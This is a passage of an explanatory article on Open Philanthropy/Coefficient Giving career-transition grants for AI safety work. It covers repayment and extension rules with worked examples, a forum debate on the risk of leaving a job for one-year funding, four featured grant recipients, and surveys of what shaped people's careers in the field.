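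If a student withdraws temporarily, Open Philanthropy by default pauses the grant and moves its end date back by the length of the absence, on the understanding that the student will return and finish. The grant amount stays the same. If the delay makes the degree more expensive, the student has to request the extra money separately, and Open Philanthropy may refuse.

If a student switches to part-time study and plans to graduate later, the funder also extends the grant and may divide the rest of her stipend into smaller payments. If she keeps her original end date, she returns tuition money in proportion to the drop in tuition and living money in proportion to the drop in enrolled hours. For example, a student might have $20,000 for a final year's tuition and $24,000 for living costs. If her tuition fell to $12,000 and her hours fell by half, she would return $8,000 of the tuition money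 and $12,000 of the living money.

By default, the funder extends a grant by no more than six months in total. A student who goes half-time with a full year of study left needs two years to finish, which is six months more than the default allows. She should ask for an exception before changing her enrollment.

Students must also report any other award of more than $1,000 for tuition or living costs, including pay for a research or teaching assistantship. The funder decides these cases individually, but it doesn't normally let two awards cover the same expenses unless the other funder explicitly intends its award as a supplement. This matters for doctoral students because a department may offer them a teaching post long after the grant began. A student who won her grant by arguing that teaching left no time for research would also have to explain why she then took the post.

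On the program page, Coefficient Giving asks recipients to report any other income they receive during the grant period, including from paid work. It sets no minimum amount, so a student with a weekend job would be safest reporting it.

### Rules for everything else

Recipients of grants for internships, independent study or career exploration should write to the funder if they plan to accept anything that pays for their time before the grant period ends.

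A recipient who takes a full-time job or abandons the funded activity returns the share of the grant that covers the remaining time. A $30,000 grant for six months is $5,000 a month, so someone who starts a full-time job after four months owes $10,000.

The hospital network engineer in the invented budget may not have the $10,000 she would need to return under the proportional rule, which makes no allowance for costs that come early. She planned to spend $4,500 a month on living costs and a total of $3,000 on courses, exams and travel. If she had paid the full $3,000 by the end of month four, she would have spent $21,000 and have $9,000 left. She would then have to find another $1,000 or ask for an exception. Anyone whose plan has large early expenses should keep a reserve or ask at the start how the funder would treat them.

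The grant normally pauses while a recipient has temporary income from a paid bootcamp or research mentorship program, a short job, or another funder's grant for a different purpose. She lives on that income, then returns to her original plan with the grant money she has left. The six-month limit also applies here and is cumulative, so a three-month program followed by a four-month contract would exceed it.

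A part-time job alongside the funded activity extends the grant by one week for every 40 hours of paid work. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a person with a six-month, $30,000 grant who works 20 hours a week during the last two months. She would work roughly 170 hours, or a little over four weeks, so her grant would run for seven months. If she preferred to stop at six, she would return $5,000 for the time she no longer planned to spend on the funded activity.

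The example assumes that the job ends after month six. If she kept it, she would do the last two months' worth of study at half speed, and the grant would run to the end of month eight. The formula also counts all hours of paid work, even those that don't displace study. Someone who tutors for five hours every Saturday could argue that the job doesn't affect her 40 hours of weekday study, but the funder would have to agree.

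Under the strictest rule, recipients who get money from another funder for the same purpose normally return the part of the grant that covers the overlapping months. They can keep both only if the other funder explicitly intends its money as a supplement and confirms this directly.

The table applies these defaults to the $30,000 grant.

| Change | If the grant is extended | If it ends on time or early |
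|---|---|---|
| Full-time job after month four | Not the default | Return $10,000 |
| Paid full-time program in months four to six | Grant ends after month nine, nothing to return | Return $15,000 |
| Job of 20 hours a week in months five and six | Grant ends after month seven, nothing to return | Return $5,000 |
| Another grant for the same study in months four to six | Not the default | Return $15,000 |

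None of these rules requires a recipient to repay money because her plan failed. Someone who studies for six months and then can't find a job in AI safety has still done what the grant paid for.

Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Individuals* covers taxes, payment dates, currencies and reporting for individual recipients. Institutions have a separate guide. Recipients can announce a grant without prior approval if they describe it as support or funding and don't imply an endorsement. Coefficient Giving asks individuals not to list it as their employer on LinkedIn. They can instead call themselves freelance researchers and mention the funding in the description, or list the grant under honors and awards.

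### Whether to leave a job for a grant

Before the funder changed its name, a critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, advised against large career changes that relied on its money, such as quitting a job for a promise of one year of funding. The critic argued that career changes usually take more than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on staying in line with the funder's political priorities or its concern for its reputation. The critic suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder as a backstop, and giving little weight to staff assurances about future grants.

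Mathieu Putz answered with the points about one-off grants and short grant periods that affect the engineer's budget. He added that most recipients seemed to understand this when they accepted the money, since most didn't reapply.

Putz's reply answers part of the objection, since a recipient who never expected a second year has less reason to adjust her opinions to get one. But she can still run out of money before she finds work, and a firm policy of not renewing makes that more likely. The critic, who had been thinking of PhDs, then agreed that many grants could reasonably be short, but still thought recipients should ask for longer ones.

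Putz worked on the team that makes the grants, so he was well placed to know their usual length and whether people reapplied. His estimate that most recipients find paid positions in less than a year was a guess, and he gave no figures. The critic generalized from organizations and subjects that had lost the funder's support. In a related comment, the critic called the wider theory speculative but remained confident about the broad trend. The critic gave no example of a career grant that the funder had declined to renew for reputational reasons.

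Some public evidence suggests that subjects can lose support for reasons unrelated to any recipient's work. Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. It also called heavy reliance on a single funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures had declined to fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, among other topics. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to that topic again, and to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case.

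Someone who retrained for research on digital minds just before the first announcement would have had a bad year, no matter how good her work was. That supports the critic's practical advice, at least for people entering a small field that depends on one funder. It is much weaker evidence that the funder would punish someone for her opinions.

The critic also doubted that enough organizations had money to hire newcomers, but thought this could change within a year or two. Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026 suggests that it has changed, though better-funded employers won't necessarily hire newcomers.

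A newer reason for caution comes from a LessWrong discussion of capacity building. One commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety seriously in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, though the commenter thought this applied much less to policy and communications. A member of the funder's capacity-building team, answering a related question about short timelines, said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Both comments are impressions, but they add to the case for short transitions, especially in technical research.

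Because she can't count on a second grant, the engineer would need $13,500 in savings to cover a job search that ran three months over. Without that much, she should look for an employer willing to give her unpaid leave, or study part-time for longer. One year of funding is of limited use to someone starting a five-year PhD. Before enrolling, a PhD student should find out how many years the grant covers and work out what to do after that.

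### The recipients the funder features

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients on the program page. All of them now work on risks from AI or on biological risks connected with it.

| Recipient | What the program paid for | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Master's in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation | UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Three to six months of living expenses and a week's visit to an AI safety research center | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization |
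| Robi Rahman | Four months of part-time study and internships | Epoch AI, then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Cecil Abungu | A year of AI governance research, then a PhD at Cambridge | PhD research on law and AI, and work at the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa (ILINA) |

Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took BlueDot's course on AI strategy and decided to change careers. The grant let her quit and take a master's degree at the university she wanted. She later interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a test of how well language models resist "jailbreaks," prompts designed to get around their safeguards. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, she has evaluated models before their release and now looks for signs of misalignment. Her career is a good argument for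 funding degrees, although she also needed the internship to reach her current job.

Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a company that made computational biology tools easier to use. He planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in technical AI safety, but dropped the plan, with the funder's support, when SecureBio offered him an internship. During the internship he built a set of tests for how well AI agents can design proteins without human help, and SecureBio later hired him full-time. His case shows that the funder can accept a change of plan, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether the internship was paid. Under the published rules, a paid internship would normally pause or extend a grant, so it's safer to write to the funder before accepting a similar offer.

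Rahman was finishing a master's in data science at Harvard after three years of "earning to give," or taking a job mainly to donate from the salary. During the grant, he wrote software to identify endangered animals for a conservation nonprofit and helped with a Stanford report on trends in AI. These projects had little to do with catastrophic risk, but they gave him practice in machine learning. From 2023 to 2025 he worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, tracking the algorithms, investment and hardware behind advanced AI. He is now on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

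Abungu used his first grant, in early 2020, to move from constitutional law into AI governance. He spent six months at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and another six with a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His second grant, in late 2021, supports his doctorate while he works at ILINA. ILINA trains people in Africa for AI governance research and also receives money from Coefficient Giving. He told the funder that without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the PhD.

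Coefficient Giving chose these four cases and has not published how many recipients it chose them from. It features nobody who returned to an old job, left the field or had to give money back. A program could produce four such stories whether it helped one person in five or nearly everyone.

The accounts are more useful for judging what would have happened without the money. Cai thinks he would have made his move several months later. Another person, who later worked as a grantmaker, told the capacity-building team that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important, but that they would probably have entered AI governance eventually anyway. In both cases the grant brought the move forward. If AI is advancing as fast as the funder believes, a few extra months of an able person's work may be worth the price, though that is a smaller benefit than a whole career.

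### Surveys of people in the field

Open Philanthropy ran its first career survey between September and November 2020. It invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) responded. It paid each respondent $200, or gave the money to a charity of their choice, for answering a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Advisors in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields had suggested people whose careers looked especially valuable and whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. Some advisors worked at organizations the survey asked about, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

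The survey asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, and it asked about 34 organizations, writings and groups. Organizations received 60 to 70% of the credit, books and other written material 20 to 30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20%. Some of the analysis gave more weight to respondents if staff and advisors judged their careers more valuable, although staff and advisors admitted that these judgments were very uncertain.

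This survey came too early to show whether the career program works. The program started in 2020, and Eli Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences the survey recorded had taken effect between 2015 and 2018. Rose also warned that the data were mainly about success stories. People who had considered this kind of work and decided against it were largely missing.

The 2023 survey has more promising timing. The capacity-building team asked people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 respondents in the published counts, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only 14 people, or 4%, named Open Philanthropy itself. The published list doesn't count career grants separately,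 so some of the 14 may have been thinking of a career grant, while others could have meant a job there or money for a project.

The 60% figure is decent evidence that organized efforts can change people's careers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of paying individuals, and it has the same bias toward people who stayed in the field. The low count for Open Philanthropy doesn't prove that career grants are ineffective, since far more people can attend a university group than receive a grant.

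A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check what each group was doing two or three years later. Coefficient Giving could identify both groups from its applications, but it has not published such a comparison.

People argue about these grants from the cases they know. One AI safety researcher who had benefited from early-career funding wrote on LessWrong that grantmakers had already tried many small grants for study and career changes, and that no field-changing research had come of them. The researcher wanted the grants to continue, but with a higher bar. However, the researcher had no statistics and was mainly talking about a different funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Field-changing research is also a lot to expect from a few months of living costs. None of the four featured recipients clearly meets that standard, but Souly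 and Cai went on to jobs testing the safeguards and capabilities of advanced AI models.
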